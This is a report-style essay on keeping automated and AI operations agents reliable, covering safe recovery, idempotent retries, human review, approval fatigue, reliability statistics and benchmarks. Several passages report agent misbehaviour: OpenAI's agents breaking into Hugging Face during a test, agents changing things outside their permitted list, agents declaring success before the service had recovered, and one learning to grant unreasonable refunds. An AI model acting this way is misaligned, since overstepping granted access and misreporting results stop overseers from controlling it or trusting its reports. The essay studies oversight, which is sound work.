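Suppose a region has 1,000 servers and needs 600 to carry its load. If engineers restart 100 and admit all the traffic, each server gets six times the work it can handle, before counting the backlog. They can either keep traffic out until at least 600 are ready or admit no more than a sixth of it at first. Microsoft restarted large groups together, sometimes more than half of a region, and checked that the service was stable before readmitting more traffic. A velocity limit makes removals safer by keeping each step small, but restarting too few servers at a time can overload them unless engineers also restrict the traffic.

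### Tasks that may run twice

After a service recovers, it may still be unclear whether the work it interrupted was completed. If a connection fails after a request is sent, the sender cannot tell whether the receiver never got the request or completed it but the reply was lost.

Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article about the Microsoft outage, describes a hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a hospital. The supplier accepts an order, but the outage stops the confirmation from reaching the agent. When the connection returns, the agent's record still shows the order as unconfirmed. If the agent places the order again, the hospital pays for a second shipment.

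After an outage, it is unsafe either to repeat all the interrupted work or to drop all of it. Suppose an outage interrupts 200 of a hospital's orders after suppliers have accepted 20 of them. Repeating all 200 would create 20 duplicates, while dropping them all would leave the hospital without 180 deliveries.

The usual protection is an identifier for each task:

1. The agent creates the identifier and saves it before its first attempt.
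2. It sends the identifier with the order.
3. The supplier's software stores the identifier and the result together, in one indivisible step.
4. If the same identifier arrives again, the software returns the stored result and does not create another order.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. An agent can make a request idempotent by attaching an identifier, so that the receiving system can recognize a retry and not carry it out again. The agent has to use the same identifier for every attempt at a task, because the system would treat a retry with a new one as a new request. An agent that loses its memory in a restart could generate a new identifier by mistake, so it needs to store the original somewhere that survives the restart.

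The supplier must also store identifiers long enough to cover both an outage and the recovery after it. Microsoft's outage lasted almost exactly 24 hours, but some customers took longer to resume work. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checks. All were operating by Monday afternoon, more than three days after the outage began. If a supplier deleted identifiers after 24 hours, an agent that resumed work on Monday could still create duplicates, whereas keeping them for a month would cost little.

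Many suppliers' systems do not support such identifiers, so the operator also needs a reconciliation step. Before the agent resumes, software lists every task that started but has no confirmed result, looks each one up in the supplier's records, and marks it as completed, not completed or unknown. The agent can then rerun only the tasks marked as not completed, after checking that the original approval is still valid. Someone has to contact the supplier about the unknown ones, as a hospital employee in the article's example did by telephone.

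A missing confirmation email is poor evidence that an order failed. Microsoft extended the period in which its mail system retried delivery from 24 to 48 hours, so a confirmation could arrive long after the agent had resumed work. All queued business mail eventually arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for over 30 days expired. PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* warns that rerunning automated workflows without checking their earlier status could create duplicate requests or conflicting records.

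Late messages can also trigger new changes. An operations agent that receives alerts by email might read yesterday's warning about a failed database and switch to a standby, even though the original recovered hours ago. Emailed alerts therefore need an age limit, like any other monitoring data.

The agent's permissions can also return in stages, starting with read access so that it can help with reconciliation, then changes it can undo, and only later payments and deletions. A team can rehearse this with a test supplier that accepts an order but sends no confirmation. After the team disconnects and restores the agent, the supplier's records should contain exactly one order.

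## Deciding where human review helps

Suppose a company's automation makes a thousand changes a day, and an engineer needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten people. Reviewing only the riskiest 2 per cent would take an hour and 40 minutes.

How much harm the shorter review prevents depends on two rates:

share of harmful changes stopped = share that the selection sends to a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer catches

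The table applies this formula to a company where 100 changes a year would each cause an outage.

| What people review | Harmful changes they see | Share they catch | Outages prevented per year | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change, carefully | 100 | 75% | 75 | 83 hours |
| Every change, out of habit | 100 | 15% | 15 | Much less |
| The riskiest 2%, carefully | 80 | 75% | 60 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
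| The riskiest 2%, out of habit | 80 | 15% | 12 | Much less |
| A random 2%, carefully | 2 | 75% | 1 or 2 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Carefully reviewing every change prevents 15 more outages a year than carefully reviewing only the riskiest 2 per cent. Preventing each of those 15 takes nearly 2,000 hours of review, about a year's work for one engineer. A large cloud provider might accept that workload, but its reviewers would also have to stay careful through hundreds of harmless changes a day.

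Rating changes by reversibility and blast radius is a reasonable way to select the risky ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a simpler method that several coding tools use. They let an agent work freely inside an isolated area and ask a person only when an operation crosses its boundary. For infrastructure, that boundary could be the one between test and production.

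A team can check its selection rule by applying it to the changes behind past incidents and counting how many it would have sent to a reviewer. The rule would miss some. For example, the policy data that crashed Google's Service Control in June 2025 would probably have looked routine.

### How often reviewers catch a dangerous change

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

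Anthropic published the study to support an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Engineers protecting their own production systems might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had not been told what the study measured. Still, the testers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

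The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Most permission requests are harmless, so we can't conclude much from the high approval rate alone. But the gap between the two rates is large enough to suggest that people read plans more carefully than single commands, even though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

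Many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and linked 105 of them to user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

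Approval fatigue adds to an older problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

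Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online workers with nothing at stake. An engineer who will be woken if a change fails is more like the experts. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that even expert scientific reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and that training helped little.

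Amazon responded to the Kiro outage by requiring peer review for production access. If two reviewers each independently catch 30 per cent of bad changes, together they catch 51 per cent. The second reviewer adds less if they can see the first one's approval, or if both rely on the same misleading summary. A colleague who approves an engineer's access before the work begins also cannot know which commands an agent will later run.

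### What a reviewer needs to see

Better information can raise the detection rate considerably. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless because the danger lies in earlier steps. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has permitted the recipient and the tool, but not the contents. An operations agent could create the same problem by moving a live database onto a disk named "old-copy" and later asking to delete that disk.

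Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
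| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of combining them into one statement is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with each of the two fullest displays.

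Reviewers also block useful work. With the fullest display, they refused about 14 per cent of safe requests. At that rate, a reviewer who checked all of a company's thousand daily changes would wrongly refuse about 140, compared with about three if they checked only 20.

These volunteers caught about three quarters of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven. The tasks differed, but half of the volunteers' requests were also unsafe, whereas the testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. People tend to miss things more often when they are rare. A good selection rule therefore puts more harmful changes in front of the reviewer and also makes the reviewer less likely to miss each one.

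Operators can measure how often their reviewers catch dangerous changes by planting a fake one in the queue each working day and using software to block it from running. After 12 weeks, a team that had caught 45 of 60 would estimate its detection rate at 75 per cent, give or take 11 points. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, so they should resemble the mistakes behind real incidents.

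### Approval, veto, audit and policy

Approving each change before it runs is only one way to involve a person.

| Form of review | How it works | Best suited to | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The change waits until someone accepts it | Rare changes that are hard to undo | The exact command and target, its combined effect with earlier steps, and a way to undo it |
| Veto | The change runs after a set time unless someone objects | Changes that can wait, such as shrinking a service | The same facts, the deadline, and whether anyone else has looked |
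| Sample audit | Someone checks a random sample afterwards | Frequent changes that are easy to undo | What the system measured, what it did, and what happened in the following days |
| Policy approval | Someone approves a rule that covers many future changes | Large numbers of similar changes | A list of past changes that the rule would have allowed or blocked |

The wording of a refusal matters in every form of review that allows one. If an engineer refuses to let an agent restart one database, the agent may propose restarting another. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of answering.

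A veto takes less of people's time than approval, but the change goes ahead if nobody responds. If reviewers open 60 per cent of the notices in time and catch 75 per cent of the harmful changes they read about, they stop only 45 per cent of all harmful changes. When nobody is watching, an approval step delays useful changes, but a veto step lets harmful ones through. Operators should therefore use a veto only where they could tolerate the change running by mistake.

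A sample audit cannot prevent the first failure of its kind, but it can show whether a type of change still needs approval. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for this:

clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

A team that can tolerate one bad change in a hundred needs about 300 audits that find no errors, which takes 30 days at ten a day. The result holds only for the type of change the team audited. It also assumes that auditors find every error. If they find 75 per cent of errors, the team needs 400 audits.

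Policy approval takes the least effort per change, provided the policy really decides something. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, including seven that went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, and a second reviewed only those a model had flagged. The third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

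The group that wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6 per cent for the group that reviewed every action and 53.9 per cent for the group with the model. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw, while the group that reviewed every action approved 40 per cent. Yan could not isolate the reason. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

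An operations team's rules would differ from these, since engineers know their systems and can enforce a ban through credentials. Still, the experiment suggests counting how many rules require asking for approval. If most do, reviewers will still face approval fatigue, and the team should turn as many of those rules as possible into firm limits.

### When people see only the hardest cases

When automation handles the easy incidents, people lose the practice that prepares them for the difficult ones. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described this problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they do not know how to automate. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, yet designers expect them to take over when something unusual happens. They must also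 watch for faults in a system that seldom fails, which people do badly.

Engineers can lose practice quickly. If ten engineers handle 300 incidents a year, each handles about 30. If an agent then resolves 95 per cent of the incidents, each engineer handles only one or two a year, all of them incidents the agent could not resolve. At that rate, a new engineer might need ten years to see as many incidents as a colleague used to see in six months.

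People called late also lack context. An engineer who has followed an incident from the start knows which measurements changed first and which repairs made no difference. Someone who joins after 40 minutes has to reconstruct all that while the service is down.

Malik lists skill loss among engineers' concerns about autonomous operations and recommends redefining their job as teaching and governing AI systems. That may help with morale and careers, but it does not give engineers practice at repairing a network. Malik also reports that automation freed 40 per cent of engineers' on-call time, so there is time for drills. A team could also give engineers a random tenth of routine incidents to diagnose by hand while the agent only observes. Those repairs would be slower, so it makes sense to choose mild incidents.

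### Whether agents should respond first

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should replace engineers as first responders to alerts. In Tane's view, teams set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often. An agent could investigate thousands of weaker signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for that day of the week. It would dismiss false alarms, fix what it could, and call a person only for something new, with the evidence assembled. Some fixes would run automatically, and others would be proposed as code changes for an engineer to accept or reject. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

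Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but fears that in a complex one they will attempt several repairs and make matters worse before anyone is called. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault and the effects of every failed repair, possibly while the agents kept making changes. Hochstein also expects agents to become harder to predict as models improve, and gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, something no reasonable colleague would have done to finish a task.

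Malik takes a third position, relying on limits and automatic rollback in place of approvals.

The evidence for Tane's proposal is strongest for investigation. An agent with read-only access can do little damage, and even an imperfect diagnosis gives an engineer a useful start. Tane suggests a trial that takes little effort. For two weeks, an agent posts its diagnosis of the team's noisiest alert before anyone investigates, and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent missed. The team gets its own figures, but only for an alert that is usually a false alarm.

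The proposal is weaker where it relies on agents to call for help when stuck. Kaddour and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested greatly overestimated their chances of success. An agent that was equally overconfident about its repairs would often keep trying when it should call for help.

Simpler automation has already behaved much as Hochstein fears. In the AWS outage of October 2025 and the Microsoft outage of November 2026, automatic responses to apparent faults made matters worse. There is less evidence about language-model agents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can build further actions on an initial wrong decision, but the example is hypothetical. The mechanism is well established, but nobody has measured how often agents trigger it.

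Malik's record of no severe incidents caused by the system is, if accurate, encouraging for routine repairs. It hardly tests Hochstein's prediction, because the agents handled only incident types that had qualified for automation, while engineers handled the hard and unfamiliar incidents.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the team decides in advance when the agent must hand over. For example, ordinary software could withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and call an engineer after two failed repairs or ten minutes, whichever comes first. Claude Code's automated reviewer similarly returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The engineer should receive a list of every change the agent made, marking which ones it reversed and which are still in progress.

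For severe incidents, the software can call an engineer at the start, while the agent investigates. Suppose there are 20 such incidents a year and the agent resolves 18, so the early call interrupts someone unnecessarily 18 times. In the other two, the engineer arrives ten minutes sooner and sees the failed repairs as they happen instead of reconstructing them later. A company whose outages affect millions of people should accept those interruptions, but a team of three might reasonably choose to be called only if the agent fails.

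### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. The Act also requires companies that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Having an approver who accepts every request within seconds would be poor evidence of compliance.

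For the category that includes critical infrastructure, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

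Most autoscalers and operations agents will probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The category covers AI systems intended as a "safety component" in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*). Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent risks to health, safety or property, or because its failure may endanger any of these (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*).

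An online shop's autoscaler fits neither description, because its failure only costs sales. An agent that controls fire protection in a large data centre fits the first. An agent that manages servers for emergency calls could fit the second, although nobody designed it as a safety system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases, so operators who are unsure whether their system fits either description should take legal advice well before December 2027.

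Guidance for physical infrastructure is voluntary but more direct. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in critical decisions and to make sure equipment can run safely if the AI fails. In a data centre, an engineer should be able to return the cooling system to fixed settings even when the agent that adjusts it has stopped responding.

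## Estimating how reliable the system is

Suppose an automated system has made 10,000 changes without causing any harm. It could still cause harm in one of every 5,000 changes on average, because a system with that rate has about a 14 per cent chance of making 10,000 changes without harm. An assessor needs to know which harm rates the record rules out, and whether the next change will resemble those already made.

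### What a clean record proves

If each change does harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n changes all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual practice is to rule out any rate at which a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. For large n, this gives:

highest plausible harm rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule for clean audits in *Counting the Bandages* is the same formula rearranged.

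| Harm rate to rule out | Clean changes needed | Time at 1,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | More than 8 years |

A single harmful change raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74, so ruling out a rate of harmful changes above one in 100,000 then takes 474,000 changes. If the team repairs the fault and restarts its count, it is assessing a new system, which needs 300,000 harmless changes.

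### When the system keeps changing

The 300 days count only if the system stays the same throughout. If it rewrites its rules every week, each version makes 7,000 changes, and a week with no harmful changes rules out only rates above about one harmful change in 2,300. At that rate, a version would average three harmful changes a week. Freezing the rules for four weeks at a time would lower the limit to about one in 9,300 if no harmful changes occurred in that time.

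Earlier weeks are still evidence about the process that produces the updates. After 30 weeks without harm, applying the formula to weeks instead of changes gives at most about a 10 per cent chance of harm in the next week. This assumes that every update is equally likely to be bad, which is reasonable if the same program writes all the updates and the same tests check them. The assumption is harder to defend for an agent whose new rules influence what it learns next. Shao and colleagues tested a customer-service agent that was stable for 50 conversations before it learned to grant unreasonable refunds.

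A success rate for a self-changing system can be hard to interpret because it averages over different versions of the system. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes a diagnostic system that learns from the incidents it handles. The system processed 10,492 production incidents in 53 days with an overall accuracy of 84.09 per cent. The paper reports that the system improved during this period, so the latest version may be better than the average, but there are far fewer incidents from which to estimate that version's accuracy.

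### How the formula can mislead

The formula is too optimistic if changes succeed or fail together. Suppose an autoscaler applies each decision to 100 servers. A record of 300,000 clean server changes contains only 3,000 decisions, so it rules out only failure rates above one in 1,000, rather than one in 100,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

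The record also covers only the conditions in which the changes took place. If 2 per cent of the 300,000 changes happened at peak load, the upper limit on the failure rate at peak load is based on only 6,000 changes, which makes it one in 2,000. Microsoft's gateway change of July 2026 caused no trouble for more than three months, until maintenance, extra traffic and a daily peak coincided.

A change can be counted as clean only if someone would have noticed any harm it did. In one service at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, one interface handles 680,000 requests a second and another handles 1,600. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KRCA* that the service's overall success rate stays above 99 per cent even when only 10 per cent of the smaller interface's requests succeed. Harm can also appear late. At UniSuper, a blank field led to a deletion a year later. It is safer to check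 each interface separately and to wait before counting a change as clean.

The formula puts an upper limit on how often harm occurs, but not on how severe it is. Suppose 99 per cent of harmful changes cause a five-minute outage and 1 per cent cause a 24-hour one. The 24-hour outages account for about three quarters of the lost time. Yet a record of 100 harmful changes has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, in which case the average outage would appear to be five minutes instead of 19. Operators should estimate the worst case from what the system's permissions allow it to do, because the worst case may not appear in its record.

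### What testing cannot show

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" that testing could not establish the reliability that aircraft control software needs. The target is typically less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing that software meets it takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also rejected running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

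An online shop's autoscaler doesn't need that level of reliability, but the same problem applies to disasters such as deleting all customer data. At 1,000 changes a day, it would take 82 years to show that such a disaster happens less than once in ten million changes, so it is much quicker to remove the system's permission to delete the data.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems". They used Bayesian inference, which updates an initial belief about the failure rate, called a prior, as data arrives. Someone who starts with no useful information and watches a system run for 300 days without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving another 300 days. A much stronger claim requires strong evidence from before the test.

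### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such evidence without exaggerating it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that an assessor may be able to justify only part of a prior. The method uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose the shop's engineers can justify 90 per cent confidence that a new version's harm rate is no higher than a, which is one in 100,000. They want to show that it is no higher than b. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent of their belief lies just above b. After n clean changes, their confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least:

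0.9(1 − a)ⁿ ÷ [0.9(1 − a)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ]

After a clean week of 7,000 changes, this reaches 95 per cent when b is about one in 8,600, much better than the one in 2,300 that the week supports by itself. If the engineers can justify only 50 per cent confidence at the start, b is again about one in 2,300.

The 90 per cent is hard to justify. The records of earlier versions are unlikely to be enough, since each version would need 300 clean days to show that it met the target. A proof that the update leaves most of the system's behaviour unchanged, along with thorough regression tests, would be more convincing. The equation also assumes that changes are independent, although Salako and Zhao show how to include doubts about that. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability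 that software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

### How well agents diagnose and repair

Tests of operations agents need to score diagnosis and repair separately. *SREGym* (2026) points out that benchmarks built on recorded data cannot test repair, because the agent has no running system to change. Three recent benchmarks use live systems: *SREGym*, *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). The figures for SREGym come from *SRE-Marathon*.

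| Benchmark | What the agent faces | Best diagnosis | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | One fault at a time | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 49.1% | 2.4% |
| Incident-Arena | 20 incidents in realistic applications | Not graded | 64.3% |

These results are much better than the first ones from ITBench, an earlier benchmark, where agents solved 13.8 per cent of reliability tasks, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. On AIOpsLab, the small model that Yang and colleagues trained for AOI averaged 42.9 per cent per attempt on 63 tasks it had not trained on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 41.3 per cent. Both models are well behind the current best.

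SRE-Marathon's repair figure is low partly because the test is hard. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, the software calls the agent only every two minutes, and about six faults are active at once. Tian and colleagues also used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Even so, no language-model agent did better than a runbook of fixed rules, which achieved 2.4 per cent.

Tian and colleagues also measured what happened when nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine language-model methods left customers with more failed or slow requests than doing nothing. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, and only slightly. Most of these results come from one run per application, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, every test of an agent should include a comparison with doing nothing.

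Incident-Arena uses the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and checks whether a repair lasts. After the agent finishes, software measures the application under continuing traffic. The software then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent made only permitted changes.

Across 3,000 trials, agents had an hour to work and typically made their first correct change within about three minutes. But only 59 per cent of the runs that applied every step of the correct repair passed. About half of the failures among these runs occurred only because the service had not recovered when the agent declared success. For example, a backlog was still draining, or the fault had left duplicate records behind. Most of the other failures among these runs broke a safety rule, often because the agent changed a setting again after getting it right.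 In about one trial in seven, the agent failed after changing something outside its permitted list.

Raising eight of the models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting increased the success rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than doubled the cost. An operator could gain more by using ordinary software to withdraw the agent's write access after a repair and to determine when the service has recovered.

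A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a valid repair. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, an evaluation in which 39.5 to 62.0 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. They also cite DBA-Bench, where human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated method.

### Whether an agent succeeds every time

A single success rate can hide a lot of inconsistency. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow rules, separates the average success rate from the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and from the stricter chance that all of them do. If attempts were independent, five attempts would give:

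| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 33% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 77% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% |

An operator running an agent unattended needs the last column, because they can't discard four bad attempts and keep the fifth in production. AOI's best-known result, 66.3 per cent, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) reports the stricter measure for agents that set policies in mobile networks. In eight of ten cases, the best system met its targets in all five runs.

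Small tests leave a wide margin of error. Dhatri C and Yashwanth, in *Executable Ground Truth*, report that three models each repaired all five incidents. The 3 ÷ n approximation is too rough for so few trials, but by exact calculation, a model that fails 45 per cent of similar incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of that perfect score. Fu and colleagues ran each task three times at each setting, or about 60 trials per configuration, which leaves a margin of at least 12 percentage points either way. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) used 20 repetitions per scenario and aimed for results that other researchers could reproduce within five points.

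Repeating a few tests many times is no substitute for testing a variety of faults. Balasubramanian summarises a study of agents repairing a live 5G core, the central part of a mobile network. Across 900 experiments, giving the agents tools raised their average success rate from 10.9 to 61.1 per cent, and larger models did not always do better. This is strong evidence that tools help, but Fu and colleagues count only three tasks in the benchmark, so it is weak evidence about other faults. Specialised agents can also transfer badly. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports that an agent designed for one diagnosis benchmark scored 5.1 per cent on another, while a general agent scored 38.0 per cent.

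Asking the agent how sure it is would take less computation than repeated runs, but may reveal very little. *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (2026) checked 80 decisions about a 5G network against a reference. Average stated confidence differed by only 0.017 between the 42 decisions that matched the reference and the 38 that did not.

### Figures from production

Operators' reports describe real incidents, but most cover only diagnosis. At Kuaishou, which runs more than 200,000 small services, a system called KRCA diagnoses failures and leaves the repairs to engineers. It identified the right service in 88 per cent of 300 past failures and the right type of failure in 79 per cent. Jiang and colleagues report that in production it was correct for 82 per cent of 483 incidents and cut the average time to locate a cause from 52 to 11.8 minutes.

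Balasubramanian lists similar systems at other operators. XiHe assisted with over 3,000 incidents in 12 months, with 94.6 per cent accuracy, but cut the time to find a cause by only 25.8 per cent, a third of KRCA's reduction. The two companies may have had different baselines or measured success differently, so neither figure is a reliable guide to what a third company would gain. DualLane, which carries out plans from pre-tested templates, had a 7.1 per cent rate of "agent-induced errors" after more than a year. Reporting that rate is unusually candid, though its significance depends on how severe the errors were.

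Balasubramanian warns that all these production reports come from the operators that built the agents, and that nobody has independently replicated them. Malik's record of no severe incidents at Microsoft has the same weakness, and an assessor would also need to know how many autonomous actions there were. A record of no severe incidents in 3,000 actions would rule out severe-incident rates above one in 1,000, while the same record over 300,000 actions would rule out rates above one in 100,000.

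### When the safeguard causes the outage

In 2017, Hochstein conjectured that most major outages in already very reliable systems involve either a manual attempt to fix a smaller problem or unexpected behaviour in a part whose main purpose is to improve reliability. He returned to these two contributors in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*. In 2026, he extended the idea to operations agents, which he considers the most complex control systems yet. His reasoning, in *Dijkstra never took a biology course* (2025), is that the features added to make systems more reliable also make them more complex.

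The race between AWS's DNS Enactors, the withdrawal of Facebook's DNS routes and GitHub's repair of 5 May 2026 fit the conjecture well. The deletions at PocketOS and UniSuper do not, and anyone who looks for failures of automation will find cases that support the conjecture.

A fair test would also need to allow for chance. If 60 per cent of a system's components exist to improve reliability, and each outage involves three randomly chosen components, about 94 per cent of outages will involve at least one of them.

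Safeguards can do more good than harm even if the conjecture is true. Suppose a service has 100 outages a year from failed machines. Automatic failover prevents 95 of them but causes two new ones, so it causes two of the seven that remain. Customers still have 93 fewer outages. But if an ordinary outage lasts ten minutes and one caused by failover lasts ten hours, total downtime rises from 1,000 to 1,250 minutes. Whether a safeguard is worthwhile can therefore depend on its few worst failures, so operators should limit how much capacity it can remove and record every time it acts on a healthy system.

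### What incident surveys can show

Incident surveys help engineers find failure mechanisms and decide what to test. Tian and colleagues based their mix of faults on Ghosh and colleagues' 2022 study of a large cloud service, in which code and configuration bugs together accounted for 39.5 per cent of high-severity incidents. This suggests that tests should include bad releases as well as broken machines.

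Surveys cannot show how risky a change is, because they count failures without counting successes. Suppose a company makes a million changes a year, 99 per cent of them automatic, and has 100 outages, half of them from automatic changes. One in 19,800 automatic changes caused an outage, compared with one in 200 manual changes, but a survey would show only that each kind caused 50 outages. The manual changes may have been harder, so the comparison also needs to separate changes by type.

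Published reports are also biased towards severe outages, as in the survey of metastable failures. Nobody outside a company can count the bad changes that a velocity limit stopped, or the automatic repairs that worked. GitHub's monthly reports are better than a collection of famous outages because they follow one company over time, but calculating a harm rate still requires the number of changes, which operators can get from their own logs.

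### Evidence an assessor should ask for

- The number of unattended changes of each type, how many did harm, and how the team would have noticed harm.
- The date of the last change to the system's model, rules, memory or code, and the number of independent decisions since then.
- Separate results for peak load, maintenance and failovers.
- The worst action that the system's permissions allow, with a test showing that the platform blocks anything beyond it.
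- Repair results from a live system, separate from diagnosis and checked again after a restart and a daily peak.
- Results for many different faults, each repeated about 20 times, including how often every attempt succeeded.
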